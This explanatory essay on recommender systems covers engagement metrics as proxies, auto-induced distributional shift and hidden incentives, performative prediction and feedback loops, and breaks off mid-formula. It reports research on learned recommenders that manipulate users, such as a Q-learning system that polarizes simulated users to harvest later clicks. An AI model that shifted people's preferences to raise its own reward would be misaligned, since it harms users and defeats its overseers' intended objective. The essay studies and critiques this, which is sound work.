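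The model also predicts that posts with more tricks will tend to have higher quality, because users need something to make up for the tricks. In survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, Immorlica and colleagues found that the correlation between how angry a tweet's author seemed and how many likes the tweet received was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed. This is weak support for the model, partly because the correlations are small and partly because likes are a strange measure of quality. Likes are a form of engagement, so anger might attract them whatever the tweet's quality.

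### Impulse and reflection

Engagement can mislead a platform even when no creator is trying to game it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) think this problem would affect even a platform that wanted only to make its users happy. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away. Kleinberg and his colleagues consider this a deeper problem than the common explanation for bad feeds, which is that platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising and so need people to stay and look at ads (ProMarket, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media*, 2025).

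In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides. There is also a probability q after each item that the reflective side is still interested. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. If the user visits at all, the expected length of the session and its expected net value are

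length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers those that come after the user would have liked to stop. The user's reflective side anticipates both and stays away if the expected value is negative.

Take v = 4, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform gradually find content with a stronger impulsive pull.

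| p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9375 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 0.9375 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only p, the p that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero net value.

A company couldn't tell which kind of feed it was running by collecting more data on session lengths. A session consists of one item plus two independent runs of further items, one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping the two probabilities leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the average session is 6 items and the user gains 14. If the values are swapped, the average is still 6 items, but the user gains only 2. The company would need other evidence, and Kleinberg and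 colleagues suggest that even a small amount could be useful when combined with a model of how people behave.

In the model, compelling content isn't always bad. Sometimes the same feature appeals to both sides of a person, and engagement and value rise together up to a point. If p is zero and the platform improves what it offers, longer sessions mean happier users. The model also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the ones that count. Most people would probably accept this for someone who scrolls until 3 a.m. and regrets it, but it is a moral assumption that the data can't confirm.

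### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Researchers can get evidence about people's reflective preferences by asking them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 US Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which appeared in PNAS Nexus in 2025.

Participants installed a browser extension that covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They then showed participants both sets in random order and asked how each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made the reader feel, whether it was political, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. The study didn't change anyone's feed, so it measures what the ranking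 selected and how people reacted to single tweets, but not how months of using the ranked feed would affect them.

The figures below are differences between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | | +0.24 |
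| Reader's view of the other political side | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The measure of hostility covers tweets that attack the side their author opposes, whichever side the reader is on. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results for the tweets' content.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to Goodhart's law. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but for political tweets the algorithm gave them what they didn't want. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test their algorithms for whether users come back. The ranked tweets did make readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

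The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and X has since replaced the ranking model. The study also can't detect how the ranking affects what people write. If users had already begun writing angrier posts because the ranking rewarded anger, the chronological feed would contain those posts too, and the comparison would understate the total effect.

The researchers also ranked tweets by stated preference, picking the ten that each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. The result was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side, which readers apparently didn't mind, were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. Readers also saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with.

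This result may reflect the available tweets as much as the readers, since the pool was tiny and half of it came from Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform with millions of posts could look for civil ones from the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried using hostility to break ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally. This greatly reduced hostility toward the other side without showing readers more tweets from their own side. But the ranking then depends on the designers' view that hostility is bad, as well as on what users say they want.

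### Replacing the metric

Companies have changed their metrics several times, and each change gives some evidence about the old metric and the new one. YouTube originally relied heavily on clicks and moved towards watch time in 2012. Watch time was a better defence against clickbait, because a viewer who feels tricked can leave after a few seconds. But it also rewards the impulsive pull in Kleinberg and colleagues' model more directly than clicks do. By 2019 the company was also predicting satisfaction, so it evidently did not think watch time was enough.

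In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which in practice meant giving more weight to comments and shares, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, so the change was not simply meant to increase usage. But angry arguments also produce a lot of comments. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents copied by former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook's researchers had warned that the change was leading publishers and political parties to shift towards outrage. It also reported that some European parties had complained that they felt pushed into more negative posts. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions.

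Parties have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and the documents don't show how angry Facebook posts would have been without the change. But the documents are still good evidence that creators noticed and responded to the new metric. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) use a theoretical model of the feedback between ranking and users' behaviour to argue that rewarding popularity in this way fuels misinformation and polarization.

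Platforms have since made more use of signals other than engagement, including surveys and "not interested" buttons. The main difficulty is that most users rarely answer surveys or press the buttons. If someone rates one post in a thousand, the company has to train a model to predict their ratings of the other 999. It then ranks posts by these predictions, which are also a proxy and can fail in all the ways described above. Predicted satisfaction is probably closer to what users value than predicted clicks are, so this is still worth doing. But companies also have to decide how much engagement to give up for satisfaction, which they can't determine from a survey.

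Another approach is to penalize particular kinds of content. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one and with a "diversified extremity" feed, which showed less from people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months, surveyed participants every week, and found that diversifying the feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This suggests that some of the toxicity in engagement-based feeds does nothing for users. However, creators had little reason to adapt to a feed used only in an experiment, so it's unclear how well the method would work if a large platform adopted it.

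### The objection from choice

Someone might object that this argument is paternalistic, because what people choose to watch is better evidence of what they value than what they tell a researcher. They might add that anyone who dislikes the feed can leave, so a company that makes its users miserable will lose them.

There are good reasons to think that engagement reflects what users value. People say in surveys that they want documentaries and then watch something else, and the survey answer isn't obviously the honest one. Choices also supply far more data than surveys do. Participants in the Twitter study slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Immorlica and colleagues themselves suggest that a platform that optimizes for engagement may lose its users if it has good competitors.

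But the threat of leaving only guarantees that users get something better than their next best option. In the example with information and arousal, suppose a user will leave when value falls below 1. The platform can then raise arousal to about 9.7 before losing the user, who would be best off at 5. If all your friends are on one platform, your next best option may be poor, so the feed can be much worse than you would like before you quit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users are free to leave and can predict exactly how much they will enjoy a visit, yet the engagement-maximizing feed still leaves them with no net gain. Real users predict less accurately, and many have trouble with self-control.

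The Twitter study also shows why users' choices alone can't establish what they value. Twitter's own randomized tests found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, but the same ranking picked political tweets that people said they wanted less. The extra time can't show that participants were wrong about their own preferences, as someone who trusts only behaviour would have to claim, because people would have stayed longer whether they were enjoying the arguments or couldn't stop reading them.

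## Auto-induced distributional shift

A recommender trains on people's reactions to its recommendations. If those recommendations change who visits or what visitors like, they also change the data that the next version learns from. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs.

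Krueger and colleagues' main example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict, and the score does not distinguish between the two. For news recommendation and many other uses, they regard the second method as a form of cheating, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it.

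### Who visits, and what they respond to

Let x stand for what the system knows about a situation, such as the type of user, and y for the response, such as which article the user clicks. The data then follow a joint distribution with two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), for example when a news site's inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same kind of user responds differently to the same kind of item. Krueger and colleagues' example is the illusory truth effect, in which seeing a false story once makes people more likely to believe it later. They presume that this also makes people more interested in similar stories.

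Either kind of shift can raise accuracy without any improvement in the model. Suppose a recommender correctly predicts 90% of clicks by sports fans and 60% of clicks by everyone else. If each group makes half the visits, overall accuracy is 75%. If most of the second group leaves, so that sports fans make 90% of visits, accuracy rises to 87%. If instead everyone stays but the second group's reading narrows until the model correctly predicts 80% of their clicks, accuracy rises to 85%.

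Concept shift is broader than preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants. A listener who discovers a band through a playlist will respond differently to its next song, but may have wanted music like that all along. Covariate shift can also occur without any change in people. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, includes item and context features in x, and lists the policy that decides what users see as one cause of changes in P(x). By that definition, a new ranking formula shifts the data as soon as it goes live, because different posts enter the log.

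Auto-induced shift is common, and it isn't always bad. An alarm that warns drivers of imminent collisions makes its predictions false because drivers brake, which changes the data as its designers intended. But Krueger and colleagues describe a medical model that predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Those patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the predictions to treat such patients less aggressively, it would harm them and make the predictions wrong.

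### Shifts with other causes

Ordinary distributional shift would happen without the system. A crash-prediction model built on summer data will have to handle snowy roads in winter, whatever it predicts. Recommenders face a lot of this kind of shift. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) lists seasons, media coverage, flash sales and marketing campaigns among the causes, and points out that modern recommenders still implicitly assume that past and future interactions come from the same distribution. The company causes a flash sale, but the recommender doesn't, so the resulting shift is not auto-induced. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because click logs don't record what caused a change.

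Performative prediction is a more closely related idea. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper represents this effect with a function D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution.

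Their example is a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence on it. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and suppose X is +1. A model with θ = 0 has no influence, so the coin comes up heads 70% of the time. Retraining on that data gives θ = 0.2, which moves the coin to 72%. Retraining again gives 0.22, then 0.222, and the process settles at about 0.2222. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data that it produces.

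But the stable model doesn't have the lowest possible loss. A model with θ = 0.25 gives heads a probability of 75% when the true figure is 72.5%, but this overconfidence makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.2000, compared with 0.2006 for the stable model. Distorting the coin therefore reduces the loss slightly, but ordinary retraining never finds this improvement because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

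Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and people's responses to a change in the model are mild enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the assumptions about how people respond and shows that algorithms with low regret, meaning that they do nearly as well as the best fixed model would have done in hindsight, achieve performative stability. A stable model is not necessarily good for anyone, because it could be a very accurate model of people whose interests it has narrowed.

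The standard version of performative prediction allows both covariate and concept shift. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes a special case, outcome performativity, in which only concept shift occurs. The original framework also assumes that deploying a given model always produces the same data. This is doubtful for a feed, since a month of one feed may affect how someone reacts to the next. Auto-induced shift does not make this assumption, and it also covers systems that act without predicting anything. The main difference, though, is that Krueger and colleagues asked which training methods lead a system to exploit its influence.

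### Feedback loops that need no incentive

A recommender can change its users even if nothing in its training rewards it for doing so. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item changes each time the item appears, typically rising after a click and falling if the user ignores it. Higher interest makes the next click more likely, so interest tends to keep moving in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues say that interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they started, and they prove that this happens under mild conditions if the user keeps seeing the same item forever.

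They then simulated five recommenders, each showing a user 5 of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. One recommender picked items at random. Two used standard algorithms that learn by trial and error. An "oracle" had access to the user's exact current interests and showed the top five items, and an "optimal oracle" had information on which items' appeal would change fastest. Interests degenerated under all five, fastest with the optimal oracle and slowest with random choice. The random recommender had no objective, so an incentive can't explain the drift it produced.

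A little noise in the oracle's choices sped up the drift because it helped the oracle find items whose appeal grew quickly, while large amounts slowed the drift down. Adding new items to the catalogue helped more reliably. When the catalogue grew fast enough, the random recommender and the two learning algorithms stopped driving interests to extremes, but both oracles continued to.

The proof depends on the assumption that interest reinforces itself. If people instead get bored with what they see often, interest settles down, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly to check which happens. They also treat users and items as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) calls this inconsistent with collaborative filtering, which recommends things to one person because similar people liked them. Users might also resist by consuming less content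 once they realize that it influences them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this behavior. In the model, such users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still benefit from the platform.

Behaviour can also change while tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. They compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step on data that earlier recommendations had influenced. They measured homogenization by pairing similar users and calculating the overlap in the items each pair had consumed. Training once made users' choices slightly more alike for a while. Repeated training made them more alike than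 ideal recommendations would have, for every method except random choice, and users gained nothing from the extra similarity.

This result depends on how the simulation pairs users. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months replicating it with what became the simulation tool *T-RECS* (2021). At first they paired users by their true preferences, whereas Chaney and colleagues had used the recommender's estimate of those preferences. Pairing by true preferences changed only one line among hundreds of lines of code, but two of the main methods then made users less alike than ideal recommendations did. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, so the simulation doesn't settle whether retraining homogenizes people.

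Other simulations reach conflicting results partly because they measure different things. Winecoff and colleagues point to a study by Aridor and others in which recommendations kept each user's choices from narrowing over time but made users more similar to each other, so the study could be cited as evidence either for or against "filter bubbles".

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

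Krueger and colleagues say that a learner (a model in training) has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its score. The learner may not act on that incentive, so they introduce further terms. The table applies these terms to a news recommender that could raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict.

| An incentive is | when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would raise the score | Some types of user are easier to predict than others |
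| Hidden | The learner would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training | Training considers only the current prediction |
| Revealed | The learner would learn it more often than chance, given enough capacity and training | Another layer of training selects recommenders after their audiences have changed |
| Pursued | The learner actually does it | The recommender drives those users away |

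Engineers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorized the answers, so engineers keep the test data out of training. The incentive to memorize still exists, but the model can't learn to act on it.

A model may fail to act on a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because another behaviour brings more reward. For example, a small model may be unable to predict which readers a headline will drive away. This makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. A recommender that does not currently act on an incentive to change its users might start when the company gives it more data.

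Hiding an incentive also doesn't prevent the behaviour from occurring by accident. The Alignment Forum post *counterfactual control incentives* gives the example of a system whose available posts all change people's minds about something. Opinions will shift whatever it shows, even if it has no incentive to push them in a particular direction. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless think that having no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than having an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve preferences might try to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

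### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments to see which training methods reveal an incentive. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of software. In each, a learner can either do well now or do worse now but improve its future data. A learner that is supposed to be myopic passes if it ignores the second option.

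In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes all the error on the first at the next step. If the first number's variance is above 0.25, this lowers the total error in the long run.

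The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step. It also moves the learner to the top row for the next step, which lowers the reward there by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating represents auto-induced shift because it improves the learner's own future situation. Unusually, a learner passes this test by defecting.

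Krueger and colleagues first trained learners with standard methods that gave no weight to future rewards, and the learners almost always passed both tests. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel to improve the training process itself. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by their latest performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the tests, although the researchers had not changed the reward or given any weight to future rewards.

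The ranking causes this. In the second test, a learner that has been defecting for a while earns −1/2 on the step when the ranking happens, while one that has been cooperating earns 0, so the algorithm copies the cooperator over the defector. Each learner's own training keeps pushing it towards defecting, but the copying pushes the population towards cooperating, and does so more often when the interval is short. A larger population is more likely to contain a few strong cooperators for the algorithm to copy.

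Surprisingly, this happens even when T is 1, so the algorithm compares results over only a single step. Krueger and colleagues explain it with an example of five cooperating learners. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 and the algorithm copies it over another learner. On the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 and the copy earns 1/2. The copy then replaces the original, which makes no difference because both already defect. If both keep defecting, they each earn −1/2 on the following step, less than the cooperators, and the algorithm begins to replace them. Defecting raises a learner's score only when it has just started to defect, so most high scorers at any time are learners that cooperated on the previous step too.

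The two possible mechanisms are thus selecting on results over a longer period and picking up a correlation between what a learner does now and what it did before. Krueger and colleagues tested them separately. To test the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer of reinforcement learning that maximized total reward over the last T steps. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

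For the second, they used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, with no weight on future rewards and no outer layer. If the learner had defected and cooperated equally often beforehand, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would defect. But a learner that has been cooperating mostly gets 0 for cooperating again. If it switches to defecting, it gets 1/2 the first time and −1/2 each time after that. Its estimate for defecting then falls until it switches back to cooperating. In 3 of 5 runs, learners settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time.

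That figure overstates how easily Q-learning fails. Of 30 runs, including those five, 10 failed. Krueger and colleagues also had to give the learner a false memory of a bad result from defecting and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The experiment still shows that setting the weight on future rewards to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. The results with population-based training are more worrying in practice, because they didn't need this special start and because companies already use A/B tests to choose between versions of a recommender.

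### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next built a crude simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the following happens:

1. The simulation picks a visitor, with more loyal types of user more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, picks an article for the top position.
3. The visitor clicks on an article according to their type's interests, and the network learns from the click.
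4. That type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in the top article's subject goes up.

The change in loyalty produces covariate shift, because user types that dislike what they see visit less often. The change in interest produces concept shift and happens whether or not the visitor clicks on the top article.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random seeds. Each trial had 20 recommenders, and population-based training copied the most accurate over the least accurate every ten steps. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, almost all users were typically of one type.

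More accurate recommenders might shift their audiences more for reasons unrelated to incentives, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those with population-based training caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive this training reveals. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't as clean as a randomized one, because shifting the audience is itself a way to become accurate.

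The biggest limitation is that the simulation's rules build in the shift by raising interest every time an article appears, and there were no real users to test whether those rules are accurate. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this. Their experiment tests only whether an extra layer of selection makes the shift faster or larger. The results also held only when the types of user started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests did.

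The simulation also leaves out the consequences of losing users. A user visits at every step, no matter how many types of user have stopped coming, and the algorithm selects only for accuracy. A company that lost nine-tenths of its audience would notice, and wouldn't promote the version responsible just because it predicted clicks better. This objection is weaker for changes in users' interests, which need not reduce traffic.

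### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates now improves the next step for the learner that replaces it. Because population-based training selects on relative performance, helping a rival is a disadvantage, and the long-term incentive disappears.

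Context swapping worked well in the two small tests, reducing failures to nearly the level seen without population-based training. Small populations with very short intervals were an exception. With ten learners and an interval of 1, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every run, context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into mostly cooperative behaviour.

Swapping learners between copies of the simulated news site failed. The method assumes that the copies are interchangeable, but these copies started with the same users and diverged as each recommender changed its own audience. A learner that had adapted to one audience then had to make predictions for another with different interests. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning harder. With population-based training, it had no noticeable effect on how much the users changed.

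If a real platform divided its users into groups and rotated versions of the recommender among them, the groups would drift apart for the same reason. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, but people in different groups would talk to each other and see posts by many of the same creators.

### Looking for the shift in real data

Most of the industrial research treats shift as an obstacle to accurate prediction. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that recommenders train on logs already affected by the deployed policy and by the platform's filtering. Felekis and colleagues developed a training method meant to keep working when the distribution changes, and tested it on Spotify's ranker for personalized playlists in an A/B test with millions of users. On data with known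 or partly known structure, the method did about as well as the standard one under familiar conditions and better after a shift. However, a ranker that performs better after a shift may still be causing shift itself.

Measuring how much of a shift the recommender caused is a separate problem. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses part of it by looking for ways to detect when a model's predictions have caused drift in a data stream. The most direct way to measure concept shift in a feed would be to randomly assign users to different policies for some months, then show everyone the same items and compare their responses. Seasons and news events would affect all groups equally, so a difference in responses would show that the policies had changed what people respond to. Researchers would have to ask further questions to learn whether people wanted different things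 or had simply found out about more of them.

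## The argument that click maximizers gain by changing their users

A recommender can change its users by accident, as in the last section's simulations. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell went further and argued that an algorithm built to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict than by showing users what they already like to click on, which is what most people assume it does. He thought that people with extreme political views are more predictable, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

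His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- What people see can change what they click on later.
- Some of these changes make people click more, or more predictably.
- The algorithm can find the content that causes them.
- Its objective rewards it for showing that content.
- Therefore it changes people in these ways.

The argument combines a claim about incentives with a claim about what has happened. As the last section explained, an incentive can exist without any system acting on it. For the conclusion to hold, the recommender must also find the content that changes people, and the effect must be large enough to matter. The political consequences require more, since a system could change many people's taste in videos without affecting how anyone votes.

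### Doubts about each premise

One can accept that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubt that present systems do. Changing what people want is hard, and clicks can rise without it, because people discover something new or because the system itself has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how temporarily boosting one category can permanently alter a feed, because the recommender finally learns that the user likes it. People can also resist by ignoring some recommendations, as the modelled users do in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025).

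A click maximizer benefits from users with concentrated interests, not from predictability alone, since a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but yields no clicks. Suppose a user who clicks on each of ten kinds of post with probability 0.30 changes, and now clicks on one kind with probability 0.60 and never on the others. Their average click probability across the ten kinds has fallen from 0.30 to 0.06, but a recommender that shows them only the one kind they click on gets twice as many clicks as before.

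The algorithm may also fail to find the content that would make people click more in future, because clicks are noisy and a single post probably has a tiny effect on someone's behaviour a month later. Even if it found such content, the gain might be trivial compared with the gain from better matching posts to people's existing tastes.

Finally, the objective rewards changing people only if it counts their later responses. Some researchers train recommenders on such an objective. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), for example, optimizes the discounted sum of rewards over a session.

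### A worked example

Suppose a recommender can show a user one of two items at each step. The user clicks on item A with a constant probability of 0.30. The probability of a click on item B starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.02 each time the recommender shows it, up to a maximum of 0.60.

| Number of showings | Expected clicks from A | Expected clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
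| 21 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 30 | 55.8 |

B's total clicks catch up with A's after 11 showings, so a long-horizon policy with 100 showings left picks B from the start. A greedy policy compares 0.30 for A with 0.20 for B and picks A. It faces the same comparison next time, so it never picks B. If the feed goes on forever and the policy discounts future clicks by a factor γ per showing, B is the better choice when γ is above about 0.84.

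The greedy policy is safe only if nothing else ever shows B, but recommenders often show items at random to collect data. After six random showings, B's probability is 0.32, and the greedy policy will choose B from then on, exploiting the change in the user without any planning.

Better matching could remove B's advantage. If the system finds, through better predictions, an item that the user already clicks on with probability 0.50, B takes 42 showings to break even with it, and B's advantage over 100 showings falls from 25.8 clicks to 5.8. If the probability is 0.60, the advantage disappears. A catalogue of a billion items may well contain such an item, so for many users improving the match is probably the easier way to get clicks. This objection weakens as a company runs out of better matches.

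A large sample largely overcomes the noise in individual clicks. One person could easily click anywhere from two to five times over 11 showings with either item, so we can learn almost nothing from their log. But across a million randomly chosen users, a rise in the click rate from 0.20 on the first showing of B to 0.22 on the second would be unmistakable. The harder problem is that showings in ordinary logs aren't random. The people who saw B twenty times are mostly those who clicked on it early, so the click rate would rise with the number of showings even if nobody had changed.

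The example doesn't specify what B is, and the recommender's calculation would be the same whether B was an acquired taste such as jazz or a conspiracy theory.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the incentive to tamper separately from the behaviour. User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can influence users' opinions and doing so would raise its expected reward. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. By this standard, a random feed that changes people's tastes is not tampering with them, because it would have shown the same things even if it had no effect on their tastes.

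They draw the incentive as a causal path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, from those opinions to later clicks, and from the clicks to the reward. Engineers can't remove the path by leaving opinions out of the model, because opinions still affect what users click. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

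Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulation to see whether a learner would exploit such a path. A recommender makes 30 political recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with click probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three sources. Each article from the opposing side multiplies a partisan user's probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that seeing many posts from the other side can make people more polarized.

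If the factor were always 1.2 (an invented figure), four right-wing articles would raise the strong left user's probability from 0.4 to the cap. The recommender would get about 0.4 clicks from those four articles and 19.5 from the next 26, for a total of about 19.9, compared with 12 if it showed only left-wing articles.

The recommender was trained by Q-learning on five simulated users, with almost full weight on future clicks. It learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing and right-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the second half showing articles from the user's own side. It showed centrists, whom the simulation's rules made impossible to polarize, what they already liked. It used the same three phases on users who had not appeared in training.

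A crude alternative policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept converging on tampering even though a policy that doesn't exploit it did nearly as well. But a sceptic could cite the same result as evidence that tampering gained little, even in a world designed to reward it. The comparison is also less clear because about three of the ten random articles come from the opposing side, so the alternative policy polarizes partisan users too.

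The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a strategy that nobody programmed, including a phase in which it shows articles the user won't click on. It can't show whether real people would respond as the simulated users did, as Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extends the idea to recommenders whose owners reward them for moving opinions in a chosen direction, but does not claim that this is happening now.

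### Predicting preference changes and penalizing them

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rules by which their simulated users changed. A company would have to learn such rules from its logs. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, propose a way to do this before a new policy goes live.

They represent a user's preferences at step t as an embedding, uₜ, and the item the user chooses as another, xₜ. The item's engagement value is xₜ·uₜ, the same sum of products that X uses to retrieve posts. Nobody can observe uₜ, so they train a neural network to estimate it from the user's past feeds and choices. A fixed formula then converts the estimated preferences into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until these match users' actual choices.

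To forecast how a new policy would change a user's preferences, a program estimates those preferences, lets the policy select a feed, draws a simulated choice from it, adds the feed and the choice to the history, and repeats. It then averages many such runs. The method depends on assuming the right formula for how preferences lead to choices. It still worked reasonably well when Carroll and colleagues gave it a somewhat wrong formula, but did worse when they made the formula more wrong.

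The company also needs some way to tell which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues choose some "safe shifts", changes they have reason to trust, and penalize policies that depart from them, without trying to define good preferences. One safe shift is no change from the initial preferences u₀. The other, which they call the natural preference shift, is the change that would occur under a random recommender. Ideally they would use the preferences people would develop if they could see everything and had full control over how their preferences changed, and the random recommender is a rough substitute.

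They measure the distance between the shift a policy causes and a safe one as

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over all steps. The distance is large when people engage with items that would have left them cold if their preferences had changed only in the safe way. Subtracting a multiple of each of the two distances from total engagement, and rearranging, gives the penalized objective

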